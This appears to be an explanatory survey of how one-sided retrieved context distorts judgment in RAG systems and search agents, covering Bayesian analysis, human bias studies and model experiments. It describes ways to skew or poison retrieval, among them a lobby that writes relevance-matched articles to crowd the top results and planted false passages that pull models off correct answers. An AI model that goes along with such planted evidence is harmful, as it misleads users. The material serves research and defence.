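# One-sided retrieved context and distorted judgment in language model agents

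## What one-sided context is and how it reaches a model

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to produce a plausible answer to whatever text it receives. In search assistants, company help desks and research tools, the software around the model fetches web pages, reports or database records and gives them to the model to use in answering the user's question. The answer then depends heavily on which documents the software fetches. If nearly all of them favour one conclusion, the answer can be lopsided even when every sentence in them is true.

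Suppose a user asks a search assistant, "Why does rent control fail?" The search returns five accurate pages. One documents landlords turning flats into condominiums after a rent cap, one describes repairs that owners put off, and the other three cover similar ground. The model summarizes them and replies that rent control fails because it shrinks the supply of housing and lets buildings decay. The search returned no pages about tenants who kept their homes, and the answer does not address whether rent control fails at all.

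The question already contained part of that result. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark with questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics, shows that models answer inconsistently about the same fact when the question presupposes a different answer. This resembles sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view a user has expressed, but here the model reasons from the question's premise without any pressure from the user.

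The rest of the result came from the five pages in the model's context, which is everything it receives before it answers: instructions, documents, tool outputs and earlier conversation. Context is one-sided when most or all of the material bearing on a question favours one answer. The model also has parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without a document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes what happens when a document contradicts that memory. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and use the same term when documents contradict one another. When all five pages agree, any objection to them has to come from parametric memory.

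### From question to answer

Systems that fetch documents for a question and have a model answer from them go by the name retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who joined a language model to an index of Wikipedia. Before anyone asks anything, a program known as an encoder converts each passage in the collection into an embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers, and passages about similar things get similar lists. When a question arrives, the encoder converts it too. The retriever, the part of the system that ranks documents and passes on the top few, then scores every passage by its closeness to the question. The usual score is cosine similarity, which Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, write as

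$$SS(d) = \frac{E(q)^{T} E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert \, \lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

where E(q) and E(d) are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The score reaches 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores, the software pastes them into a prompt together with the question, and the model writes its answer.

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ranked the best 50 of 51,898 documents for each question and, in the plain version of their system, gave the model five. That is about one document in ten thousand, and the formula does not account for which side a passage takes. Models also draw on their parametric memory. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries typed into Google, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

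A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and decides when to stop. *QAgent* (2025) formally distinguishes this from plain RAG, which retrieves once and then answers, while an agent makes a sequence of decisions, each depending on its past actions and the documents it has found. The agent in *OpenResearcher* (2026) has three tools, which return a list of results with titles and short excerpts, open a full page, and find a particular string of text within it.

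*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model reads the original question and everything it has written and retrieved so far, then either calls a tool or gives its final answer. Whatever a tool returns stays in the context for all later turns. The model decides when it has enough information, unless the experimenter sets a limit. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) allowed between 3 and 12 tool calls, depending on the experiment, and then forced an answer.

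An agent's search loop can increase or reduce an imbalance in the evidence. An agent that has just read three pages on condominium conversions may well search next for more about conversions, so an early imbalance can grow. But it can also search for evidence against the answer it currently favours, which a plain RAG system can't do because it retrieves only once.

### Where the lean comes in

Sometimes the available writing is one-sided before anyone searches it. A landlords' association might build an assistant on its own library of position papers, and no ranking rule can return a tenant study that the library lacks. Yang and colleagues' remedy tries to give the model two supporting, two opposing and one neutral document, searching as far down as rank 50. If it finds too few documents on one side, it fills the empty places by rank instead. They also observe that telling a model to weigh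 both sides cannot supply the missing material.

The wording of a query can also make the retrieved context one-sided, and people mostly slant their wording without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people for search terms on six topics. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned in one direction, and the lean correlated weakly with what the person already believed. When people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of, only 8% reported wording the search to confirm their belief.

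The researchers then assigned search terms at random. People who googled "Nuclear energy is good" ended up with an opinion 1.39 standard deviations more favourable than those who googled "Nuclear energy is bad". When ChatGPT 3.5 answers replaced the Google results, the gap was 0.50, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. In a follow-up on caffeine, everyone saw the same results under different search terms, and the difference in beliefs disappeared, which suggests that the results had caused it. The study measured people's beliefs, so it is evidence of how far wording slants the retrieved material, but it provides little evidence of how a model would handle that material.

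With a model, the question's wording has a second effect, because the question sits in the context alongside the documents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) varied the slant of health questions. Answers matched the established truth most often when the question leaned toward it, less often when the question was neutral, and least often when the question leaned away from it. Questions that leaned away from the truth often overrode documents that would have helped. To isolate the effect of wording, *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) built 11,776 questions about medical treatments from matched positive and negative templates and had models answer them from supplied documents.

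A user's guess can also steer an agent's search. In one of Xiao and Yu's conditions, the user adds a wrong guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" If the agent copies that name into its query, a keyword search favours documents that contain it.

Ranking can produce one-sided results from a balanced collection. Of twenty relevant pages on rent control, ten might defend it and ten attack it, but the five closest to "Why does rent control fail?" are likely to be attacks because those pages share the question's phrasing. Yang and colleagues note that even rankers that score candidates a second time select only for relevance and don't account for stance (whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards a claim). A property lobby could exploit this by publishing ten accurate articles, each written to match a common question, and crowd other views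 out of the top five.

The order in which an agent reads can also make its context one-sided. Xiao and Yu invented small fictional worlds in which they knew the right answer. One question asks who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. One document supports the correct name, Ines Ashdown, another supports Maren Morrow, and a third is neutral. The two versions of the test show the agent the same three results but swap the positions of the Ashdown and Morrow documents. An agent that opens only the top result has read one side in full, even though the results page listed both.

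The last route is the agent's own notes. On long tasks the history grows too long for the model to take in, so a program periodically replaces it with a summary. Min and Chen (2026) found in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* that these summaries mix what the agent observed with what the summarizer inferred, and that the agent afterwards treats both as fact. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary changed this to an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for.

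Of the open to-do items in the summaries studied, 67.7% had no source in anything the agent had observed or in the previous summary. This is an upper bound, because the automated judge errs towards marking entries unsupported. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific line of the summary. The tasks were errands in simulated apps, so the results show how a summary can misdirect an agent, but not that it biases the agent's view of a disputed question. Still, a research agent that notes "evidence so far: rent control fails" would later read that note as an established finding. Repeated summarizing can also remove exceptions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that after enough passes an agent retains only a generic version of its history.

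### Accurate, relevant and still skewed

One-sided context is easy to confuse with other bad input. If one of the five pages had cited a study that does not exist, the context would have contained a falsehood. A page about car rental would have been irrelevant. A page with a hidden instruction to recommend a certain estate agent would have been a prompt injection attack. Existing defences, as Wu and Saxena point out, look for signs such as a checkable falsehood or an embedded command, but an accurate page that argues one side contains neither.

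One-sided context is not always a fault. A search on whether smoking causes lung cancer should return pages that nearly all agree, because nearly all the evidence supports the same conclusion. Adding dissenting pages until both sides had equal numbers would create false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. It is impossible to tell from the pages alone whether they agree because the facts are clear or because something filtered them, and the weight they deserve depends on the reason.

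The usual quality checks do not reveal this one-sidedness either. The rent-control answer passes a fact-check because each claim is true, and it passes a faithfulness check because it restates its sources correctly. It is also relevant to the user's question. Yang and colleagues argue that an answer can score well on RAGAS, a set of metrics for RAG systems that covers faithfulness and relevance, while accurately repeating a one-sided context. A model that sticks closely to its documents reproduces more of their lean, so improving faithfulness can reduce balance. RAGAS does include a recall measure for how well retrieval covered the needed material. It could in principle expose the missing pages, but only after someone has decided that they belong in the answer.

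One-sided material is not hard to assemble. Two annotators examined 252 of the 588 one-sided documents that Yang and colleagues prepared. After a review of the doubtful cases, all 252 were judged verifiable, supported by their sources, and clearly one-sided.

### Measuring the effect

Experimenters therefore compare a model's answers under different contexts. For disputed questions, they commonly summarize the answers with a stance score. A judge, usually another model, marks each answer +1 if it supports the claim, -1 if it opposes it and 0 if it is neutral, and the score is the average. Six supporting answers, three opposing and one neutral give (6 - 3) / 10 = +0.3. Yang and colleagues leave refusals out, because counting them as 0 would make a model that had stopped answering look balanced. The score doesn't measure whether any of the answers is right, and a score of 0 can result from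 strong opposing opinions that cancel out.

When a question has a right answer, experimenters can plant a particular wrong one and count how often the model gives it, which yields the rate of adopting a wrong answer. If a model gives the planted answer to 90 of 200 questions when the misleading document comes first, and to 50 of the same 200 when the correct document comes first, the rates are 45% and 25%, and the effect of order is 20 percentage points. Xiao and Yu count an answer as adopted if the judge grades it incorrect and it contains the wrong candidate's full name, which can include a few answers that only mention the name. A model that declines to choose is counted as not adopting the wrong answer, so a low rate may reflect reluctance to commit rather than good judgment.

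An answer flip is a change in the model's answer when only the context changes. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) is well suited to counting flips. It asks models neutrally worded questions on 107 contentious issues with no arguments in context, with arguments for one side only, with a 3:1 mix, and with equal numbers for each side, and it repeats each test to find the most common stance. If a model supports school uniforms in eight runs out of ten without arguments, but opposes them in seven out of ten after reading only the case against, its answer has flipped. A drop from ten supporting runs to six would not count as a flip, even though the context had an effect. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model took one side at least 95% of the time without any arguments in context, which leaves almost no room for arguments on that side to show an effect. A flip is not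 in itself an error, since a model that reads a good argument should sometimes change its answer.

Change in stated probability picks up smaller movements. The experimenter asks the model for a probability before and after it reads. A model that puts the chance of a rate cut at 60%, reads five bullish articles and then says 85% has moved by 25 points. Some studies instead ask for confidence in the final answer, as Xiao and Yu's prompt does on a scale from 0 to 100. To compare that figure across different answers, researchers need to convert it to the probability of one fixed answer. If a model goes from 80% sure of "yes" to 70% sure of "no" on a yes-or-no question, its stated confidence falls by only 10 points, but its probability of "yes" falls by 50, from 80% to 30%.

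## What should be concluded from one-sided evidence

Five pages that agree can be close to proof of a claim or no evidence for it at all, depending on how the search found them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. For a claim C and evidence E,

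$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after seeing the evidence. The right side is the prior odds, meaning the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

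### The same five articles, found in different ways

A search assistant reads five articles about whether a certain herbal supplement shortens colds, and all five support the claim that it does. If an article supports the claim with probability 0.7 when the claim is true and 0.3 when it is false, one supporting article has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3.

If five teams worked separately, and the search picked their articles without regard to the conclusions, the likelihood ratios multiply to (7/3)⁵, or about 69. An assistant that started from even odds should then give the claim a probability of about 0.99.

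But four of the five articles may be rewrites of the fifth. Once the original exists, its copies will agree with it whether or not the supplement works, so each copy has a ratio of 1. In that case only the original counts as evidence, and the answer is 0.70.

The search may instead return only supporting pages, whether or not the claim is true. The assistant would then be certain to see five supporting articles in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.50.

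The articles could read much the same in all of these cases, so E has to be "this search, run in this way, returned five articles that support the claim" rather than just "five articles support the claim".

The answers also depend on the prior odds. If only one in twenty supplements of this kind works, those odds are 1 to 19, and every answer is lower.

| How the five articles reached the assistant | Starting from 0.50 | Starting from 0.05 |
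|---|---|---|
| Independent articles, picked without regard to their conclusions | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Five versions of one report | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| A search that returns only supporting articles | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Most real filters are less complete than the one in the last row. Suppose an index holds ten independent articles, and the search shows five supporting ones whenever it can find that many. It will find five 95% of the time if the supplement works and 15% of the time if it doesn't. A full page of support then has a likelihood ratio of about 6.3, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.86. With fifty articles in the index, the search can fill the page more than 99.9% of the time in either case, so the probability stays at about 0.50. With this kind of filter, the results become less informative as the index grows.

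Learning what the search left out can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the assistant discovers that the search examined twelve independent articles and dropped the seven that didn't support the claim. Each dropped article has a likelihood ratio of 3/7, so together they outweigh the five that remain, and a starting probability of 0.5 falls to 0.16.

### Selection neglect, double counting and base-rate neglect

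An assistant that answers 0.99 after a filtered search is treating the filtered results as a fair sample of the evidence, which is called selection neglect. If it answers 0.99 after reading five versions of one report, it is treating repeated or copied reports as independent evidence. This is called double counting, or correlation neglect in economics.

Base-rate neglect means ignoring how often something is true or happens in similar cases, before the details of this case are considered. An assistant that ignores the one-in-twenty base rate will answer 0.99 even when the articles are independent and the right answer is 0.78. The error grows if it also ignores copying among the articles, because it will still answer 0.99 when the right answer is 0.11.

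Each of the three errors needs a separate check, because correcting one doesn't correct the others. The assistant would have to determine what its search could have returned, trace the articles to their origins, and look up how similar supplements have fared.

A reader can also be too cautious. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe people who don't recognize that two weak positive signals of a rare event add up to strong evidence. In the supplement example, each independent article alone would raise the 5% base rate to only 11%. A reader who assesses the articles separately and averages the results will stay at 11%, although the five together justify 78%.

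### When the evidence should be lopsided

Even a fair search will return mostly support for a true claim, such as the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Agreement among the results is informative to the extent that the search would have found dissent if there were any.

A deliberate search for counter-evidence is valuable even when it finds nothing. Suppose such a search would find a sound critical article 90% of the time if the supplement didn't work, and 20% of the time if it did. Finding none is then eight times as likely if the supplement works (80%) as if it doesn't (10%). This raises a 50% probability that the supplement works to about 89%, but the increase is justified only if the assistant actually searched.

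False balance discards this kind of information. If 14 of twenty independent articles on the supplement support the claim and 6 do not, the surplus of eight gives a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁸, or about 879. A reader who started from even odds and saw all twenty would reach a probability above 0.99. If an editor instead picks three articles from each side, the supporting and opposing ratios cancel, and the reader stays at even odds. The editor could have picked the same three and three if the split had been 6 to 14, so the reader can't tell from the selection which way the evidence leans. A reader who takes the selection as a sign that researchers are evenly divided has been misled, even though all six articles are accurate.

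Showing both sides can help because the reader can examine the best objections, but the reader also needs to know that the split was 14 to 6. That count is only a rough guide, because the example treats every article as equally strong evidence, and a large randomized trial should count for much more than a blog post.

### People who know they have heard one side

Knowing that a side is missing does not correct the distorted judgment. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky gave 137 students summaries of six legal disputes. Some acted as jurors, reading both sides' arguments and voting. The rest read either the background facts alone or the background and one side's arguments, then guessed how many of 20 jurors had favoured the plaintiff. The instructions repeatedly reminded them that the jurors had read both sides. The arguments added no facts to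 the background, so the students could have anticipated much of what the other side would say.

Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who read only the defendant's guessed 9.5. The jurors guessed 11.3. The students who read one side were also more confident. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, they gave one 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for the jurors. The difference is small, but the students should have given wider ranges than the jurors, because missing one side adds uncertainty and their guesses were no more accurate.

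The bias was largest in cases where the jurors were closely divided. It was also larger when the arguments were longer and more vivid. When 203 other students watched videos of actors delivering speeches of nearly four minutes, the gap between the two one-sided groups rose from 2.8 votes to 4.9.

In the last experiment, half of the 149 students said, before guessing, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Answering this question cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, they expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker, so they already had a reasonable opinion of the other side but mostly didn't use it until someone asked.

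*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) uses a task in which the right response to one-sided evidence can be calculated exactly, unlike the right response to a lawyer's speech. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants knew these rules, so those who guessed "above" could work out that any number still hidden was 50, 70 or 90, and so 70 on average.

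In one round, participants saw the numbers 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two more numbers were hidden, and counting each as 70 brings the average down to 110. The median answer among 74 participants was 120. In a control group of 38 who also saw the two 70s, the median was 110.

Enke measures neglect on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 means ignoring the hidden numbers completely. Across all rounds, filtering raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6. Participants differed sharply, and for 60% of them the most typical answer was either correct or ignored the hidden numbers. Expected earnings on the estimates were €6.33 with filtering and €10.32 without.

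Participants who had seen the true answers to six earlier tasks did no better. A short reminder to think about the numbers they could not see cut neglect by about half. In another variant, the hidden number could only be 70, so correcting for it was easy, yet participants neglected it more when the visible numbers were awkward to add up. Enke concludes that participants often did not think of the hidden numbers at all. That fits the effect of the extra question in the jury study and suggests that a prompt about the missing evidence reduces neglect more than general feedback about errors does.

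*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also reports strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where players learn from other people's outcomes. But filtering does not make the error inevitable. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) models managers who learn about job applicants from past searches, each of which ended once a good candidate appeared. In the model, managers who understand that the candidates' qualities are independent still learn the truth from these cut-off records, while those who expect a bad run to reverse itself become too pessimistic.

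### People who hear one report several times

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) studies double counting in a similar way. In one round, described in the working-paper version (Enke and Zimmermann, 2013), four computers independently estimated an unknown quantity as 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group of participants received these four numbers. The other group received the 12, then the average of 12 and each of the other numbers, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6.

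Participants in the second group knew how the reports were produced and could recover the original numbers with simple arithmetic (doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives 9). Both groups should have answered about 7.75. Averaging the four reports without this correction gives 9.88, because each report includes the 12. In that early sample, the median answer was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second.

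Enke and Zimmermann's published experiment had 47 people in each group. On a scale where 1 means treating the reports as fully independent, the median was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 without. The median for overlapping reports barely changed when the stakes were tripled (0.65), but fell to 0.00 in a simpler version of the task. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* therefore attributes the error to how people approach a moderately complex problem, since most participants had the necessary computational skills. Directing their attention to the original signals had large effects.

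The error also appeared outside the number task. In the 2013 version, participants read two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts of German economic growth and again gave the shared information too much weight. Trading with other people did not correct the error in an experimental market, where it pushed asset prices above or below their true value, depending on whether the repeated number was high or low.

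### How common is base-rate neglect?

The cab problem is the textbook example of base-rate neglect. In a city where 15% of cabs are blue and the rest are green, a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies a cab as blue. Bayes' rule gives a 41% chance that the cab was blue, but many people answer 80%.

Psychologists disagree about how general base-rate neglect is. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, points out that research on conservatism, going back to Edwards in 1968, found the opposite, that people move too little from their starting probability. Shavit also cites Koehler's 1996 article, which disputes that base-rate neglect is universal, and a 2022 study by Stengård and colleagues, which tested a much wider range of problems than most demonstrations, where base rates are very low.

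One of Enke and Zimmermann's variants shows base-rate neglect in a task unlike the standard problems about rare diseases and cabs. The 48 participants knew that the unknown number came from a bell curve centred on zero. They received four independent signals, each with random error of the same spread as the bell curve. The prior should therefore get the same weight as one signal, which makes the right estimate four-fifths of the signals' average. In a round where the signals averaged -1,168, the right estimate was about -934. The median answer was -1,168, which gives the prior no weight. Enke and Zimmermann describe the neglect as essentially complete and uniform across this group. But the task was abstract, so the result is weak evidence about people who have a familiar base rate and a reason to care about it.

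Base-rate neglect and double counting appear to be separate failings. Enke and Zimmermann measured both in their 2013 sample and found no significant association between them.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, a commentary on Koehler's article, Levi (1996) argues that Koehler pays too little attention to the difference between being permitted and being required to adopt a base rate as one's probability. It can also be hard to choose the reference class, the group of similar cases that supplies the base rate. Suppose 5% of all herbal supplements work, but 30% of those that have reached a large trial do. If this supplement has reached one, it is unclear which figure applies. Starting from 30%, the probability that it works is 0.97 after five independent articles and 0.50 after five versions of one report. Starting from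 5%, the probabilities are 0.78 and 0.11. The choice matters most when the evidence is weak, which is also when the documents are least helpful in making it.

### Do language models make these corrections?

*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models reason from the samples they have without accounting for how those samples arose, and lists base-rate neglect among the symptoms. This is a reason to expect models to struggle with one-sided evidence, but the argument is conceptual, and experiments so far have tested only parts of it.

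In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) examined how evidence changes a model's confidence, using versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o from the first half of 2024. They took questions paired with a correct supporting text and altered the text. In the "incomplete" condition, they removed about half the sentences. A careful reader's confidence should then fall as much as the accuracy of their answers.

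| Model and questions | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, half the text | Stated confidence, full text | Stated confidence, half the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, science | 84.1% | 77.0% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o, science | 91.5% | 82.0% | 98.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, mathematics | 95.1% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 97.0% | 77.4% | 99.1% | 96.0% |

Confidence fell in every row, but by much less than accuracy did. On trivia questions, many of which the models could answer without any text, both measures changed by less than three points.

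When GPT-3.5-turbo read false reasoning for mathematics problems, its stated confidence rose from 74% without any text to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. GPT-4o did better, with its stated confidence dropping significantly across the question sets when the evidence was false.

The results on unreliable evidence are mixed. Some texts gave the right answer but based it on guesswork or vague memory. GPT-4o's stated confidence on science questions was 90.2% after reading these and 98.6% after reading sound explanations, so it seems to have discounted the poor ones somewhat. Yet when Kim and colleagues measured confidence from output word probabilities or repeated sampling, poor explanations raised it slightly. Both models also stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous one, but they were more accurate with the anonymous source,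 even though both versions contained the correct answer.

These experiments have two limits as evidence on one-sided context. The researchers removed half the sentences without regard to which side they favoured, so they did not systematically remove one side's evidence. They also recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, not in one fixed answer, so the figures do not show how much its belief in the original answer changed.

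*WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) comes closer to testing selective presentation. Models read mystery stories written to draw attention to the wrong suspects while leaving enough clues to find the right ones. In one story, 31 of 37 usable runs, across eight models, named the same wrong set of people. Models picked one incriminating sentence as a key clue 25 times and never picked the adjacent sentence, which pointed to innocence. But the pilot covers only two stories, and it shows models failing to use evidence they were given rather than failing to allow for evidence they couldn't see.

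Neither experiment hides one side of the evidence under a rule that the model knows, as Enke's does with people, so neither can measure how much of the right correction for the filter a model would make. That measurement would be the most direct test of selection neglect. For double counting, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares models' answers with exact Bayesian ones, and other experiments vary the number of repeated documents.

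*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested whether models update sensibly on the evidence they are given by having them judge a case presented by a prosecution or a defence. Large models' estimates correlated moderately with the Bayesian answers, but models of all sizes deviated from them, even when told to follow Bayes' rule. They gave too little weight to weak later evidence that contradicted a strong early signal.

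*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) found the reverse, that models consistently discounted earlier evidence. It tested them on quantities that could change over time, where some discounting of old evidence is sensible, so the two results need not conflict.

A model can correctly identify counter-evidence and still give an answer that doesn't reflect it. In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark where new information can undercut an earlier conclusion, several models correctly labelled an update as weakening the conclusion but still affirmed the conclusion in the same turn.

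Models respond to a stated prior. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave models intensive-care records and raised the stated prior risk from 10% to 90% while holding the current evidence fixed. The models' estimates rose by 26.2 percentage points. Bayes' rule would require a rise of 80 points if the current evidence were uninformative, but only about 26 points for a single patient if the evidence favoured one outcome by roughly 25 to 1. The 26.2-point rise alone therefore can't show whether the models gave the prior too much weight or too little.

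Seeing an earlier judgment worsened a model's estimate more often than it improved it. Models also reacted more strongly to signs that a patient's breathing was worsening than to matched signs of improvement, and prompting did not make their updates reliable.

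## Experiments in which retrieved text contradicts what the model knows

Researchers can directly test how much a document influences a model by having it contradict something the model already answers correctly. They have run many versions of this experiment since 2021, and most of the figures on how readily models abandon a correct answer come from this work.

### How the experiments work

The experimenter first asks the model questions without any documents and keeps the ones it answers correctly. The experimenter then asks those questions again, together with text that supports a wrong answer, and counts how often the model changes its answer. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) gives an example in which a model answered from memory that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, then answered 97 billion after reading passages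 with a false figure.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, call the result the misleading rate and define it as

$$\text{misleading rate} = \frac{\text{questions where the model gives the planted answer and not the correct one}}{\text{questions the model answered correctly without documents}}$$

When comparing how easily models are misled, it matters which questions are counted, because models differ in how much they know. Yigit-Sert gave GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 49. Given three false passages, the models failed on about the same share of the questions they had answered correctly (56.8% for GPT-4o and 56.3% for Llama). Overall accuracy makes GPT-4o look harder to mislead, largely because it started with 25 more correct answers.

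The design also needs a control with accurate text, since any added text might change an answer. In the same experiment, GPT-4o lost 37.8% of its correct answers and Llama lost 41.7% when given three Wikipedia passages retrieved using the correct answer. The false passages therefore increased these losses by only 19 and 15 percentage points, respectively.

Yigit-Sert attributes the losses after Wikipedia passages to retrieved text overriding memory, and suggests that some passages were noisy or incomplete. The confidence ratings suggest a milder explanation. Wrong answers score 0 if hedged, 1 if neutral and 2 if assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher after the false passages than after the Wikipedia ones. Because the maximum score is 2, the errors after Wikipedia passages averaged at most about 0.4, so most of them must have been hedged. GPT-4o may often have replied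 that the passages didn't settle the question, which counts as an error here even though the model hasn't adopted a false answer.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting only responses that give the planted answer. Two small models gave that answer in at most 0.3% of responses when shown the unedited text, so the edit caused nearly all the switching recorded with edited text.

### Why the early results disagreed

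The first experiments suggested that models often keep their original answer when retrieved text contradicts it. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that supported a model's answer and swapped in a different name. In one altered passage, the British fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) reports that models in the 2021 study kept their original answer in up to 20% of cases on Natural Questions and up to 75% on a set of questions about news articles. In contrast, *ClashEval* (2024) found that models often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from the retrieved text.

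Kortukov and colleagues reversed the design by keeping the questions that a model answered wrongly and supplying a real document containing the right answer. In one case, the model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the correct answer in the document was cholera. Across six question sets, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B kept their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. However, Llama 2 and Mixtral replaced one wrong answer with another about a fifth of the time.

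A 2024 study by Xie and colleagues largely reconciles these results. They argued that swapping a name leaves incoherent text, so they had a language model write whole false passages instead. In one passage, Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and a government website given as support. Models changed their answers more often when the false text was coherent. But when Xie and colleagues supplied several passages, some agreeing with the model's memory and some contradicting it, the models often favored the ones that agreed. The same model can therefore accept a false answer when given one document but keep its original answer when given several that conflict.

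Kortukov and colleagues found that their models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the document, which may explain why models keep answers that the document contradicts. When asked who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show, one model kept its answer of Beyoncé, although the document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. To test this, the researchers added the model's old answer after the document, under the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of cases in which Llama 2 7B kept its old answer from 1.4% to 12.5%.

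A retriever that returns five coherent pages supporting one answer, and none that mentions the alternative, creates the conditions in which models most easily abandon the answer in memory for the retrieved one. The model may remember the alternative, but nothing in the context supports it.

Some results suggest that even a little opposing material can help. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026) reports that on health questions, one helpful document in an otherwise misleading set made answers substantially more accurate. But this may not help every model. When Yigit-Sert replaced one of the three false passages with an accurate one, GPT-4o's losses fell from 56.8% to 45.9%, but Llama's stayed about the same, at 58.3%.

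### Telling the model which source to trust

Many deployed systems instruct the model to answer from its documents. Zhou and colleagues measured the harm this does when a document is wrong. They took questions from three standard sets, changed one assertion in a passage to support a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, and tested 15 systems under two instructions. Under the strict instruction, the model must treat the documents as "the primary source of truth", even if they appear mistaken. Under the soft instruction, it may use the documents but should prefer its own knowledge when they conflict with well-known facts.

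The table gives the misleading rates on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the false statement within the passage.

| System | Soft instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| Average of seven large commercial models | 9.8% | 21.9% |
| Average of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 24.5% | 37.0% |
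| Average of four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 37.6% | 48.0% |

The strict instruction gave a higher rate in every comparison, and the average gap across the three question sets was 10.9 to 13.5 points. The strict instruction requires this behaviour, so the higher rate is expected. More usefully, the rate stayed above zero under the soft instruction, even for strong models from 2026. On English medical exam questions, GPT-5.6 chose the planted option for 9.8% of the questions it had answered correctly alone.

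The high rates for search agents are worrying because these systems are built to read retrieved text. But the comparison can't show that their training caused the problem. The agents differ from the other models in more than training, and each system's rate covers only the questions it could answer unaided, so the question sets differ. Zhou and colleagues also switched off live search and gave every system fixed passages, so the agents couldn't look for a second source.

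Human annotators checked 1,000 of the edited passages and judged that 88.1% met every criterion, including fluency and support for the wrong answer. Counting only the approved passages widened the average gap slightly, from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

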